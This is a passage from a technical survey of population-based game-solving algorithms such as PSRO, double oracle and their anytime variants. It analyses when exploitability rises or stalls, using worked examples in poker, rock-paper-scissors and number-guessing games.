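In poker, the solver used for scoring changed some comparisons but not others. Double oracle beat fictitious play in Leduc poker under either way of scoring fictitious play. In Kuhn poker, the exploitability of fictitious play under uniform weights was still far from zero after a hundred iterations, but that of the same population's restricted equilibrium fell much faster after about twenty. Projected replicator dynamics seemed clearly better than double oracle in Leduc poker when each method used its own solver for scoring, but there was little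 difference when both were scored with the restricted equilibrium. Scoring both with projected replicator dynamics improved double oracle's curve and narrowed the gap.

Wang and colleagues suggest scoring all the methods with whichever available solver gives the lowest curve, and switching solvers if the curves cross. This makes sense because the exploitability of any mixture over a population is an upper bound on the population exploitability, so the lowest value is the tightest bound. The comparison can still mislead if every available solver misses the low-exploitability mixtures in one population but finds them in another.

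Wang and Wellman found that training against the least-exploitable mixture does not necessarily produce better populations. A new policy may leave that mixture almost unchanged, so the next round of training has nearly the same target and adds a similar policy.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a program-writing system to design the two solvers separately, and the system produced different rules for training and scoring. They then built a simpler version with a single rule for both. On games held out of the search, its exploitability was typically about 13% lower. They had also changed other parts of the algorithm, so the gain cannot be credited to the single rule alone.

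### Discarding or overwriting policies

The proof that population exploitability cannot rise assumes that every old mixture remains available, which is no longer true if the method deletes policies. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed-size window of policies, and once it is full, each new policy replaces an old one. The paper limits the population's size because a fixed number of training games has to cover all the stored opponents, so a large population leaves few games against each.

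To choose which policy to drop, they solve the restricted game, set aside the policies that its equilibrium uses, solve the game again for the remaining policies, and repeat until none are left. From the last group, they drop the policy with the smallest weight. In the five-strategy chain, this rule always drops the lowest strategy, because every strategy beats all those below it. With room for only two policies, the result is:

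| Newest strategy | Policies kept | Population exploitability with the window | Population exploitability if nothing is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 3.69 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 0 | 0 |

The rule discards strategy 1 because that strategy loses to everything else in the window, even though it is the least exploitable of the first four. A window that is too small can also rule out the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, population exploitability is always at least 2/3 when only two moves are stored.

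A window of two is extreme. Liu and colleagues found that keeping 30 policies worked well in Leduc poker and Goofspiel. In Leduc, performance was worse when they dropped policies at random or dropped none, so deleting policies can be worth the risk when training time is short. But they tracked the exploitability of a restricted equilibrium, so their results do not show whether population exploitability ever rose.

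A method can also lose an old policy without deleting it. In *NeuPL*, all the policies share one network, so training a new policy may change how the earlier ones play. If it does, the old mixture is no longer available and the proof does not apply. In Zhang and colleagues' Goofspiel estimates, the exploitability of one version of *NeuPL* rose from 0.34 to 0.37 over two checkpoints. If the policies were fixed, this rise would have to be an estimation error, but with a shared network the population itself may have got worse. Saving a frozen copy of the network at each iteration would restore the guarantee but take more storage.

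### Other ways to score a population

Several other scores need only a payoff table between stored policies, so they take much less compute than population exploitability. One of them is relative population performance, which Yao and colleagues take from Balduzzi and colleagues. It compares two populations by the value of the game in which one player may mix only the policies in the first population and the other only those in the second. In the three-strategy game, a population that contains only strategy 2 beats one that contains only strategy 1 by one point, but its population exploitability is 4, compared with 2 for the population it beats.

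Effective diversity measures how much the policies used in the restricted equilibrium win from one another. It averages the payoffs between them, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities, and counts losses as zero. For rock, paper and scissors, it is 1/3, because the first policy wins a point in three of the nine equally likely pairings. In the five-strategy chain, the restricted equilibrium uses only one policy at each iteration, so effective diversity is always zero, both when population exploitability is 2 and when it is 0.

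Other diversity scores reward a new policy for producing results unlike those already in the table. Formally, they try to enlarge the gamescape, which is the set of results that mixtures of a player's policies can achieve against the opponent's stored policies. Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability. In their example, the opponent plays ordinary rock-paper-scissors, while the player also has a strong version of each move that beats the ordinary version of the same move. The player has stored scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and the opponent has stored only rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. The player's winnings, including those for two candidate policies, are:

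| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half strong rock | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |

Strong scissors gets the same results as scissors against every strategy the opponent has stored, so it does not enlarge the gamescape. The mixture of rock and strong rock does enlarge it, but only because it does worse than strong rock against rock. Adding strong scissors raises the payoff the player can guarantee from 1/5 to 1/3 and lowers population exploitability from 0.8 to 0.67. Adding the mixture leaves both unchanged. A score based on this payoff table would therefore rank the mixture above strong scissors.

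Yao and colleagues instead look at the policies themselves. They call the set of all mixtures of a player's stored policies the policy hull, and their training method rewards a new policy for being far from it. The distance depends on how the policies choose their actions, so strong scissors counts as new even though no stored opponent policy would reveal the difference. By the same argument as before, enlarging the hull never raises population exploitability. But it does not always lower population exploitability, contrary to what Yao and colleagues suggest. The mixture of rock and strong rock also lies outside the player's old hull, and adding it leaves population exploitability at 0.8.

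## Algorithms designed to keep exploitability from rising

Adding policies to a population cannot raise the lowest exploitability that a mixture of them can reach. If a run keeps all its policies, any rise in the exploitability it reports therefore comes from the choice of mixture. The simplest fix changes which mixture the program reports without changing training. Other algorithms change how the program computes the mixture, which also changes the opponent that each new policy trains against.

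### Keeping each player's best mixture so far

Since exploitability has a separate term for each player, a program can keep the row mixture that guarantees the highest payoff L so far and the column mixture that concedes the lowest payoff U so far, and report that pair. Its exploitability after t iterations is

(lowest U so far) − (highest L so far)

A new iteration can lower the first term or raise the second, but never the reverse, so the reported figure cannot rise.

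In tabular double oracle, this takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm already computes both best responses to expand the populations. For example, the CAP-DO program of Wang and colleagues calculates both bounds at every iteration for its stopping test, so it would only have to store two mixtures and two numbers.

In the three-strategy game, the reported exploitability becomes 2, 2, 0 instead of 2, 4, 0. In the 100-strategy chain, it stays at 0.02 until the last iteration, when it falls to 0. But this method can choose only among mixtures that double oracle has already proposed. At the second iteration of the three-strategy game, a mixture of strategies 1 and 2 would have an exploitability of 4/3, but double oracle never proposes it. In 2024, McAleer and colleagues tested a version of PSRO that keeps its best restricted equilibrium, and it did slightly worse than the purpose-built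 method they compared it with.

The method is less reliable when best responses come from reinforcement learning. A badly trained opponent wins less than a true best response would, so the mixture it faced looks less exploitable than it is. Choosing the mixture with the lowest measured loss therefore favours mixtures whose opponents were badly trained.

Suppose a run lasts 20 iterations and every mixture would lose 0.30 to a true best response. The trained opponent usually wins the full 0.30, but one time in ten training fails and it wins only 0.05. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. After a failure, the program reports a loss of 0.05 and keeps that mixture until another scores lower. A longer run has more chances to fail, so its reported loss is less reliable.

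One remedy is to train a fresh opponent against the selected mixture and report how much it wins. If it wins more than the old estimate, the program can replace the estimate with the higher figure and select again. A check that needs less compute is to look up in the payoff table how much the policies added later win against the selected mixture. The highest of those winnings is a lower bound on the most the mixture can lose.

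### Anytime double oracle

Anytime double oracle, which McAleer and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes the least-exploitable mixture of the population's strategies at every iteration and uses it as both the reported strategy and the training opponent. To find this mixture, it solves a separate game for each player, in which that player can use only strategies in the population but the opponent can use any strategy.

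1. Find the row player's mixture that guarantees the most against every column strategy in the full game. Call the guaranteed payoff L.
2. Find the column player's mixture that concedes the least to any row strategy in the full game. Call the conceded payoff U.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other player's mixture that is not yet in the population, and add it.
4. Stop when neither player has such a response.

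Because the populations only grow, L cannot fall and U cannot rise, so the exploitability U − L never rises. In the three-strategy game, exploitability goes from 2 to 4/3 to 0.

Step 3 must add a strategy that is not already in the population. At the second iteration of the three-strategy game, the mixture plays strategy 1 with probability 2/3 and strategy 2 with probability 1/3. Strategies 2 and 3 both earn 2/3 against it, but strategy 2 is already in the population. If the oracle returned strategy 2, the population would not change, every later iteration would repeat this one, and exploitability would stay at 4/3.

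Ties like this are normal because lowering what one response earns usually raises what another earns, and the minimum lies where the two are equal. In the five-strategy chain, strategies 2, 3 and 4 all earn 2/3 against the least-exploitable mixture at the third iteration, but only strategy 4 is new. Ordinary double oracle avoids the problem because no strategy in the population can gain against a restricted equilibrium, so any strategy that gains must be new. McAleer and colleagues warn that new best responses may be hard to find with reinforcement learning, and suggest rewarding the learner for differing from earlier policies.

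When the algorithm stops, its mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Let w be the value of the restricted game, in which both players may use only their populations. Restricting a player's opponent never hurts that player, so L ≤ w ≤ U. In the row player's one-sided game, the column player's equilibrium strategy mixes only best responses to the row player's mixture. If no new best response exists, the column population contains all of them. In the restricted game, the column player can therefore keep the row player's payoff to at most L, so w ≤ L. The same argument for the other player gives w ≥ U. Therefore L = w = U, and exploitability is zero.

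Every iteration before the last adds at least one strategy, so there can be at most one more iteration than there are strategies to add. Range of skill, an earlier algorithm by Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch, also solved one-sided games, and its exploitability never rose. But it added a strategy from the unrestricted player's equilibrium mixture, which is impractical to compute in a large game. Anytime double oracle needs only a best response at that step, though its first two steps still require linear programs that are too large to solve in big games.

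### Regret minimisation against a best response

RM-BR double oracle, from the same 2022 paper, replaces the linear program with repeated play. For the row player, it starts with equal weights on the stored policies. It then finds the column player's best response to that mixture, shifts weight towards the stored policies that do better against this response, and repeats.

At the second iteration of the three-strategy game, the program starts with strategies 1 and 2 at one half each. The best response is strategy 3, which beats strategy 2 but only draws with strategy 1, so weight moves to strategy 1. Once strategy 1 has more than two thirds of the weight, the best response becomes strategy 2, which beats strategy 1 and draws with itself, so weight moves back to strategy 2. The average weights settle near two thirds on strategy 1 and one third on strategy 2, which is the least exploitable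 mixture of the two.

The exploitability of average play is the sum of the two players' regrets divided by the number of rounds. Here one player sees the other's mixture before choosing a best response, so in every round it earns at least as much as any fixed strategy would. Its regret therefore cannot be positive. After n rounds, the average mixture guarantees a payoff within R/n of the best that the population allows, where R is the regret of the player adjusting the weights.

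With ten stored policies, payoffs between −1 and 1, and multiplicative weights, R/n is at most √(2 ln 10 / n). Lowering this bound to 0.05 takes about 1,840 exact best responses per player per iteration, whereas double oracle needs one. In Leduc poker, McAleer and colleagues used 100 best responses per iteration and made 1,000 weight updates for each one.

If each player's mixture is within ε of the best that the population allows, exploitability at any iteration can be at most 2ε higher than at any earlier one, however many iterations separate them. This is because every reported pair is at most 2ε above the population exploitability, ε for each player, and the population exploitability never rises. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.1.

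### Training one opponent continuously

Anytime PSRO makes this practical by training a single opponent policy throughout each iteration without restarting it. The opponent trains briefly against the current mixture, the algorithm adjusts the mixture's weights, and the opponent resumes training. At the end of the iteration, the opponent joins its own side's population. In their 2024 tabular experiments, McAleer and colleagues alternated 600 times per iteration between 1,333 training games and 33 weight updates for each player. Anytime PSRO uses the same number of training games as PSRO.

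The 2ε guarantee carries over only if the opponent is an exact best response at every weight update, and in practice it lags behind. Suppose that in the three-strategy game the opponent has learned only strategy 2 when the iteration ends. Strategy 1 loses a point to strategy 2, while strategy 2 draws with itself, so the weights move towards always playing strategy 2, which has an exploitability of 4. Double oracle makes the same mistake. More training between weight updates lowers the risk but takes more games. McAleer and colleagues suspect that Anytime PSRO was less steady than PSRO in a tiny version of Battleship because the iterations were too short for the weights to settle.

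*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a closely related method developed at about the same time. They stress that the one-sided game makes the payoff table unnecessary, because the weights depend only on games against the learning opponent. In their poker experiments, each algorithm trained 100 policies with 10,000 games each, a million in total. Filling a 100-by-100 payoff table with 1,000 games per cell takes another ten million.

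Efficient PSRO starts each iteration with weights that preserve the old mixture's payoff against the previous average response, whereas Anytime PSRO returns to equal weights. It also trains several policies in parallel, arranged in levels. Each policy trains against all those on lower levels, including unfinished ones, and the lowest unfinished policy is the first to stop training and become permanent. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the program solves each one-sided game exactly, a response to the old mixture earns no more against the new mixture than against the old one. As with Anytime PSRO, the guarantee weakens when the solutions are approximate.

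### Adding a mixed policy

Best responses are normally pure, so a population for rock-paper-scissors needs all three moves to support the equilibrium. A single mixed policy that plays each move a third of the time would be enough. In 2024, McAleer and colleagues proposed Self-Play PSRO, which tries to add a mixed policy of this kind at every iteration.

While running Anytime PSRO, the program also trains an extra policy for each player. The opponent trains against the player's whole mixture, including the extra policy. The extra policy trains against the opponent, and the program keeps adjusting the mixture's weights. At the end of the iteration, the program adds two policies to each population: the usual best response, and the average of all the versions of the extra policy from that training.

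In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the population contains only rock. The opponent learns paper, the extra policy learns scissors, and weight moves to the extra policy. The opponent then turns to rock, the extra policy turns to paper, and so on. At any moment the extra policy is nearly pure, but its average over time contains all three moves. If it spent equal time on each, the average would be the equilibrium strategy after a single iteration, but equal time isn't guaranteed. McAleer and colleagues describe the average only as a rough approximation of an equilibrium that takes little computation.

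This process depends on the changing weights. When the researchers instead trained the opponent against a fixed restricted equilibrium, the opponent tended towards one pure response and the extra policy towards a pure response to that. The average was then just another pure strategy. In two games, exploitability rose sharply in some phases of training.

Self-Play PSRO trains its extra policy on games the opponent is already playing, so it needs no additional games, but it does need computation to train another network. It still adds best responses, so it keeps Anytime PSRO's convergence guarantee. Its reported mixture can get worse, though, because good weights are harder to learn when there are more policies to weigh and one of them keeps changing. McAleer and colleagues found that exploitability tended to level off higher than in Anytime PSRO and could rise slightly. They suggest switching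 to Anytime PSRO later in the run but have no rule for when to switch.

### Why the safest mixture can be a poor training opponent

The least-exploitable mixture is the best to report, but it may be a poor choice to train against, because adding a policy may barely change the mixture. Wang and Wellman tested a version of PSRO that trained each new policy against this mixture. In Kuhn poker, it converged slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points. In Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields, it could converge more slowly.

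A symmetric game shows how far this can go. It has a safe strategy, fifty tricks numbered 1 to 50, and a solid strategy:

- every trick beats the safe strategy by 1 point;
- every trick beats all lower-numbered tricks by 2 points;
- the solid strategy beats the safe one by 0.9 and every trick by 3.

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the solid strategy. Both start with the safe strategy, and when several new strategies tie as best responses, the oracle returns the lowest-numbered trick.

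Double oracle adds trick 1 and puts all the probability on it, because trick 1 beats the safe strategy. The solid strategy earns 3 against trick 1, so exploitability rises from 2 to 6. But because double oracle is now playing only trick 1, it adds the solid strategy next and reaches equilibrium at the third iteration.

Anytime double oracle also adds trick 1 but keeps playing only the safe strategy. Trick 50 earns 1 point against the safe strategy and 2 against any lower trick, so playing trick 1 with any probability would raise what trick 50 can win. The tricks are still the best responses to the safe strategy, so the algorithm adds trick 2, then trick 3, and so on.

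| Iteration | Double oracle | Double oracle, reporting the best mixture so far | Anytime double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 51 | 0 | 0 | 1.94 |
| 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anytime double oracle meets its guarantee throughout, because exploitability never rises. For fifty iterations it never falls either.

Anytime double oracle can also do better than reporting the best double oracle mixture so far. In the five-strategy chain, double oracle and Anytime double oracle add the same strategies in the same order. The best double oracle mixture so far has an exploitability of 2 until the last iteration, while Anytime double oracle reaches 1.6, 1.33 and 1.23 before then.

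An approximate solution to the restricted game can be a better training opponent than either the exact equilibrium or the safest mixture. In the game with the tricks, suppose the solver stops at an even mixture of the safe strategy and trick 1. The solid strategy earns 1.95 against this mixture and the other tricks earn 1.5, so the next policy is the solid strategy. Any mixture of the two that plays trick 1 more than one time in eleven also leads to the solid strategy. The even mixture's exploitability is 3.9, compared with 6 for the restricted equilibrium and 2 for the safe strategy.

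Wang and Wellman turned this into a solver called regularised replicator dynamics. It starts with equal weights on all stored policies and repeatedly shifts probability towards those that earn more than the average. It stops when the exploitability within the population falls to a chosen threshold λ. A threshold of zero would require an exact equilibrium, while a very high one would leave the weights equal. In Leduc poker, every threshold they tested up to 0.6 beat double oracle, with the best results at 0.35 and worse results on either side.

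These mixtures also tend to be less exploitable in the full game than exact restricted equilibria. From this, Wang and Wellman conclude that low full-game exploitability usually makes a mixture a good training opponent, except at the extreme, where the mixture stops changing.

If the best responses are exact and the solver can reach the threshold every time, the run ends with a population that contains a λ-equilibrium of the full game. To get closer to an exact equilibrium, the user has to lower λ or switch to double oracle. The method does not prevent exploitability from rising during the run. The automated search in which Li and colleagues used language models to write new solvers did not prevent this either, because it scored each solver by its exploitability after a fixed number of iterations. Exploitability could rise and fall before then without affecting the score.

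### Choosing the addition that most improves the population

Global PSRO, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, trains responses to several mixtures and keeps the response that most improves the population.

1. Choose several mixtures over the population. One comes from an ordinary solver, such as the restricted equilibrium, and the rest are random.
2. Train a response to each mixture.
3. For each response, estimate what the population exploitability would be if that response joined, using regret minimisation against a learning opponent.
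4. Add the response with the lowest score, together with the opponent trained while evaluating it.

In the game with the tricks, the second round starts with the safe strategy and trick 1. About ten in eleven random mixtures play trick 1 often enough for the solid strategy to be the best response, and the best response to the others is another trick. Adding the solid strategy would lower population exploitability to 0, while adding trick 2 would leave it at 2, so Global PSRO adds the solid strategy. A few random mixtures can be enough because nearby mixtures usually have the same best response.

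Training and evaluating a separate network for every candidate would take a lot of computation. Global PSRO uses one network for all responses and another for all evaluating opponents, and gives each network the relevant mixture as an input. The evaluation still uses part of the training budget.

Estimation errors can also mislead the selection, as they do when a program keeps the best mixture so far. A candidate whose evaluating opponent trained badly looks good. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by testing each evaluating opponent against the old population's mixture as well. If it wins less there than the earlier evaluation did, it is probably weak. The score is

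estimate + (1 − p) × (old estimate − what this opponent wins against the old mixture)

where p is the probability that the new mixture gives to the added policy. When p is small, the new mixture is probably close to the old one, so a much lower estimate is suspicious and the correction counts almost in full. Suppose the old estimate was 0.40:

| | Estimate | Won against the old mixture | p | Corrected score |
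|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.358 |
| Candidate B | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.336 |

Candidate A has the lower estimate, but its evaluating opponent was weak, so the program picks candidate B.

Global PSRO reaches an equilibrium whenever PSRO with the ordinary solver would, provided that all best responses are exact, the ordinary solver's mixture is always among the candidates, and the method breaks ties in favor of the response to that mixture. If either of the last two conditions fails, the method could keep choosing a policy it already has when no candidate improves the score. Because it scores one addition at a time, it can also pass over a policy that would help only in combination with another.

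The score applies to the population, so the exploitability of the population's restricted equilibrium can still rise. The mixture from the evaluation step is a better strategy to play than that equilibrium because the program chose it to be hard to exploit in the full game.

### Virtual double oracle

Virtual double oracle has the players use multiplicative weights throughout a single long run, instead of solving the restricted game separately at each iteration. The players report the average of everything they have played. From time to time, the program checks for a best response to the opponent's average and adds it to the restricted game. An older method, online double oracle, is similar but resets to equal weights whenever it adds a policy, which discards the learning so far.

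In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang and colleagues avoid this reset by giving the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. This takes little computation, because the number of rounds and the opponent's average strategy are enough to calculate what the policy would have earned in all past rounds. If two existing policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new policy has weight 3, the player chooses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The first two keep their 2:1 ratio, whereas a reset would give each policy a probability of 1/3.

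The regret bound includes a penalty for each addition, equal to the logarithm of the factor by which the total weight grows. In this example the total doubles from 3 to 6, so the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. If each new policy were initially played half the time and each player's population grew from 1 policy to 50, the penalties would total about 34 per player. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a suitable learning rate and 100,000 rounds, the average strategies would have an exploitability of at most 0.052 within the population. Resetting to equal weights adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the population size each time, or about 148 in total for the same growth.

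The bound requires exact payoffs, a fixed learning rate and a program that never discards policies. It covers only the policies found so far, so the discovery gap must be added to it. The rate holds as the population grows only if the total penalty from adding policies grows no faster than the population. Wang and colleagues support this condition with measurements but do not prove it for all games.

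Reporting an average also limits sudden rises. As in fictitious play, round t can raise full-game exploitability by at most D/t, where D is the payoff range, even if a newly added policy has a serious weakness. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the 100 rounds after round 10,000 can raise it by at most about 0.02 in total.

The players' current strategies can still change abruptly. With Wang and colleagues' learning rate of 1/11, a new policy that would have earned 0.1 more per round than an existing one over 1,000 rounds starts with about 8,900 times the existing policy's weight. Almost all play then moves to the new policy, much as in double oracle. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the exponent by a discount when rebuilding the weights. A discount of 10 reduces the factor from 8,900 to about 2.5, but it also weakens the regret bound for the same addition costs. The best discount differed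 between games and was often larger when best responses were inexact, and Wang and colleagues have no rule for choosing it before a run.

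## Games in which exploitability stays high for very many iterations

An algorithm that keeps exploitability from rising may still fail to lower it, as Anytime double oracle did for fifty iterations in the game with the tricks. In some games, exploitability stays high for more iterations than any computer could run. One possible reason is that every equilibrium mixes an enormous number of strategies. Another is that a simple equilibrium exists, but best responses approach it only in small steps. A third is that the solver misses a short route to an equilibrium because it uses only the payoffs between stored policies.

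### Equilibria that need a great many strategies

Generalised rock-paper-scissors arranges n strategies in a ring. Each one beats the strategy before it by a point, loses a point to the one after it and draws with the rest. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and no strategy may earn a positive amount against an equilibrium mixture x. Strategy i earns xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₊₁, so

xᵢ₋₁ ≤ xᵢ₊₁ for every i

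At equilibrium, the probabilities never fall as one moves round the ring two places at a time. This path returns to its starting point, so all the probabilities along it must be equal. If n is odd, the path visits every strategy, so the only equilibrium plays all n equally often. Double oracle adds pure strategies, so it cannot reach this equilibrium until it has added them all.

*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument with a ring of six strategies. But when the number of strategies is even, the walk visits only half of the ring. Playing the first, third and fifth strategies one third of the time each is an equilibrium, so a population doesn't need the other three.

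Low exploitability takes far fewer strategies, even in an odd ring. If a player mixes any k strategies equally, each opposing strategy beats at most one of them and earns at most 1/k, so exploitability is at most 2/k. With 1,001 strategies in the ring, mixing 20 is enough to bring it down to 0.1. Exploitability under double oracle may still be 2 until the last iteration, because always playing the newest strategy is an equilibrium of every restricted game until the ring is complete.

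Zhang and Sandholm study a string-guessing game with a similar gap between exact and approximate solutions. One player writes a string of k binary digits and the other tries to guess it. The guesser wins a point if the whole string is right, and the writer wins a point otherwise. In equilibrium, the writer must choose all 2ᵏ strings equally often, or the guesser would guess the most likely one. The guesser must also guess all strings equally often, or the writer would choose one that is guessed less often. With 20 digits, double oracle therefore needs all 1,048,576 strings for each player to reach an exact equilibrium, whatever strategies it starts with and however it breaks ties.

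An approximate equilibrium comes much sooner. When both players hold the same t strings, each mixes them equally and the guesser is right 1/t of the time. The writer could gain 2/t by switching to a new string, which would win every round, and the guesser could gain nothing, so exploitability is 2/t. At the next iteration, the writer has added a string that the guesser lacks and always writes it. The guesser loses every round but could win every round by guessing that string, so exploitability returns to 2. The guesser then adds the string, and the populations match again.

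| Iteration | Writer's strings | Guesser's strings | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

Exploitability first reaches 0.01 at iteration 399, when each player holds 200 strings, whether the strings have 10 digits or 1,000. To get this result, a user has to stop at the right iteration or report each player's best mixture so far. The pattern also assumes that players add a response only when it raises their payoff. If the writer kept adding unguessed strings while already winning every round, it would stay one string ahead, and exploitability would remain at 2 until the strings ran out.

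A small population can contain an approximate equilibrium of any game, because the number of strategies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number available. Lipton and colleagues established this result, and *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games* (Babichenko, 2013) gives a new proof. The sampling argument is to draw m plans at random from an equilibrium strategy and play them equally often. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the opponent has n plans, and m is above 2 ln(n)/ε², then some draw guarantees a payoff at most ε below the game's value. For 10³⁰ opposing plans and ε = 0.1, about 13,800 plans are enough.

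Drawing the sample requires knowing the equilibrium, so the argument does not help an algorithm find those plans. Exact equilibria can need many more plans. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the equilibria of symmetric games with random payoffs use about half of all the strategies.

### Climbing one number at a time

The bigger-number game, also by Zhang and Sandholm, has a very simple equilibrium that double oracle takes very long to find. Each player names a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. With five numbers, the row player's winnings are:

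| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **1** | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The highest number beats all the others, so the only equilibrium is for both players to name it. Suppose both populations start with only 0. When they contain the numbers from 0 to m, the restricted equilibrium is to name m every time. Against m, the number m + 1 earns 2 and every higher number earns 1, so double oracle adds m + 1. Exploitability stays at 4, the maximum in this game, until the populations include the highest number. The game has the same structure as the growing chain, but its margins stay constant instead of increasing.

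A better mixture of the stored numbers helps only a little. The highest number in the game beats everything in an unfinished population by at least a point, so population exploitability cannot fall below 2:

| Numbers stored | Exploitability of the current mixture | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 0 to 2 | 4 | 2.22 |
| 0 to 3 | 4 | 2.08 |
| all but the highest | 4 | just over 2 |
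| all | 0 | 0 |

Training against a different mixture does not reduce the number of iterations needed. If t is the highest number in a mixture, t + 1 beats everything in it and wins the extra point whenever the opponent names t. Numbers above t + 1 also beat everything but never win the extra point. The best response to any mixture is therefore at most one above the highest stored number, whether the mixture comes from double oracle, fictitious play or Anytime double oracle. Only an inexact learner could add a higher number, because it may return a response that wins 1 where t + 1 would win 2.

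The convergence rate of online double oracle does not rule out high exploitability for very many iterations either. Wang and colleagues give a rate proportional to √(K ln K / T) after T rounds, where K is the size of the larger final population. If the players must climb through a million numbers, K is about a million, and the expression stays above 1 for roughly the first 14 million rounds.

### Fitting a million numbers into sixty positions

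A game that lists a million numbers is a large game, so a long run on it might seem unremarkable. Zhang and Sandholm make it small by having the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time from the left, without seeing each other's digits. The game needs to track only the difference d between the numbers written so far. If the next digits are a and b, the new difference is

2d + a − b

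- If d is 0, the new difference is −1, 0 or 1.
- If d is 1, it stays at 1 only if the leader writes 0 and the other player writes 1. Otherwise it grows to 2 or 3.
- If d is 2 or more, it grows to at least 3. The lead can never shrink back to one, so the game can end at once with a win worth 1 point.

After each digit, an unfinished game is in one of three situations: the players are level, the first leads by one, or the second leads by one. If they write 8 and 7, which are 1000 and 0111 in binary, the first player leads by one after every digit and the win is worth 2. A game with 20 digits has about 60 positions, not counting its endings, but each player has 1,048,576 plans.

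In the equilibrium that double oracle should reach, both players write 1 every time. If both players start with random numbers, the larger of the two is on average about two thirds of the way up the range. The highest stored number rises by at most one per iteration, so a 20-digit game takes at least about 350,000 iterations on average.

### How the bounds depend on ties and starting policies

In the bigger-number game, the restricted equilibrium and the best responses are unique at every iteration, so the length of the run doesn't depend on unlucky tie-breaking. Zhang and Sandholm's other examples restrict the game more tightly and make less favourable assumptions about the algorithm. In the table, "worst case" means that an adversary makes the choice so as to prolong the run. Each game has a size parameter k, and each run takes exponentially many iterations in k.

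| Game | Plans per player in the smallest equilibrium | Starting policies | Ties between restricted equilibria | Ties between best responses | Exploitability before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String guessing | 2ᵏ | any | any | any | 2/t when both hold the same t strings |
| Bigger number | 1 | random | none occur | none occur | 4 |
| Bigger number, all wins worth 1 | 1 | random | none occur | worst case | 2 |
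| A version with payoffs that do not sum to zero | 1 | worst case | worst case | any | 1/k |
| Matching pennies with k − 1 easy decisions | 2 | worst case | worst case | worst case | 2/k |

In the third game, the way ties are broken matters a great deal. Every number above m earns 1 against m, and an adversary breaking the tie always picks m + 1. If the oracle instead picked at random among the tied numbers, the remaining distance would roughly halve at each iteration, and climbing a million numbers would take about 15 iterations.

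Only the last two games resemble poker, because their full game trees are small. The first three are compact only because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. If every sequence gets its own branch, the tree of a k-digit game has more than 2ᵏ endings, so the number of iterations is exponential in the number of digits but not in the size of the tree.

In the fifth game, chance picks one of k decisions. One is matching pennies, and in each of the others player 1 always wins by choosing 1. Player 1's first plan is to choose 1 everywhere, which loses at matching pennies to an opponent who chooses 0. At each iteration, player 1 adds a plan that beats player 2's current plan everywhere, but player 2 simultaneously adds a slightly different plan that the new one does not beat. Exploitability stays at 2/k for 2ᵏ⁻¹ iterations, which is 0.2 for 512 iterations when there are ten decisions.

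None of the responses that Player 2 adds in this run gain anything, so the run depends on double oracle accepting such responses. Zhang and Sandholm point out that the example fails if the algorithm adds only responses that gain at least some minimum amount. Their other examples still hold under this rule. They do not know whether the rule guarantees a reasonable number of iterations in every zero-sum game tree.

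### A short route outside the solver's information

In other games, equilibrium can be reached quickly, but a solver that uses only the payoffs between stored policies does not do so. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any such solver, an adversary can build a game while the algorithm runs that makes the solver add every strategy or never converge. The solver's mixture depends only on payoffs already in the table, so the adversary can work out the mixture before deciding how the next strategy will perform.

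The adversary compares the most that any stored strategy earns against the current mixture with the least that a best response earned against any earlier mixture. If the first amount is smaller, the adversary picks a number c in the gap between them and adds a strategy that beats every earlier one by c. This strategy earns c against any mixture of the earlier ones, so it is the best response now but was not at any previous iteration. Once all N strategies are in place, the last one beats all the others and is the only equilibrium strategy. If there is no gap, the best response is a strategy that PSRO already has. The run then makes no progress, and if the gap never reopens, it never converges.

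The theorem concerns the number of iterations and does not determine how high exploitability stays during them. With a solver that finds restricted equilibria, the adversary could halve c at each iteration, and exploitability would fall to about 0.002 by the eleventh. If the adversary instead chose c = 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, exploitability would still be 1.02 after 50 iterations.

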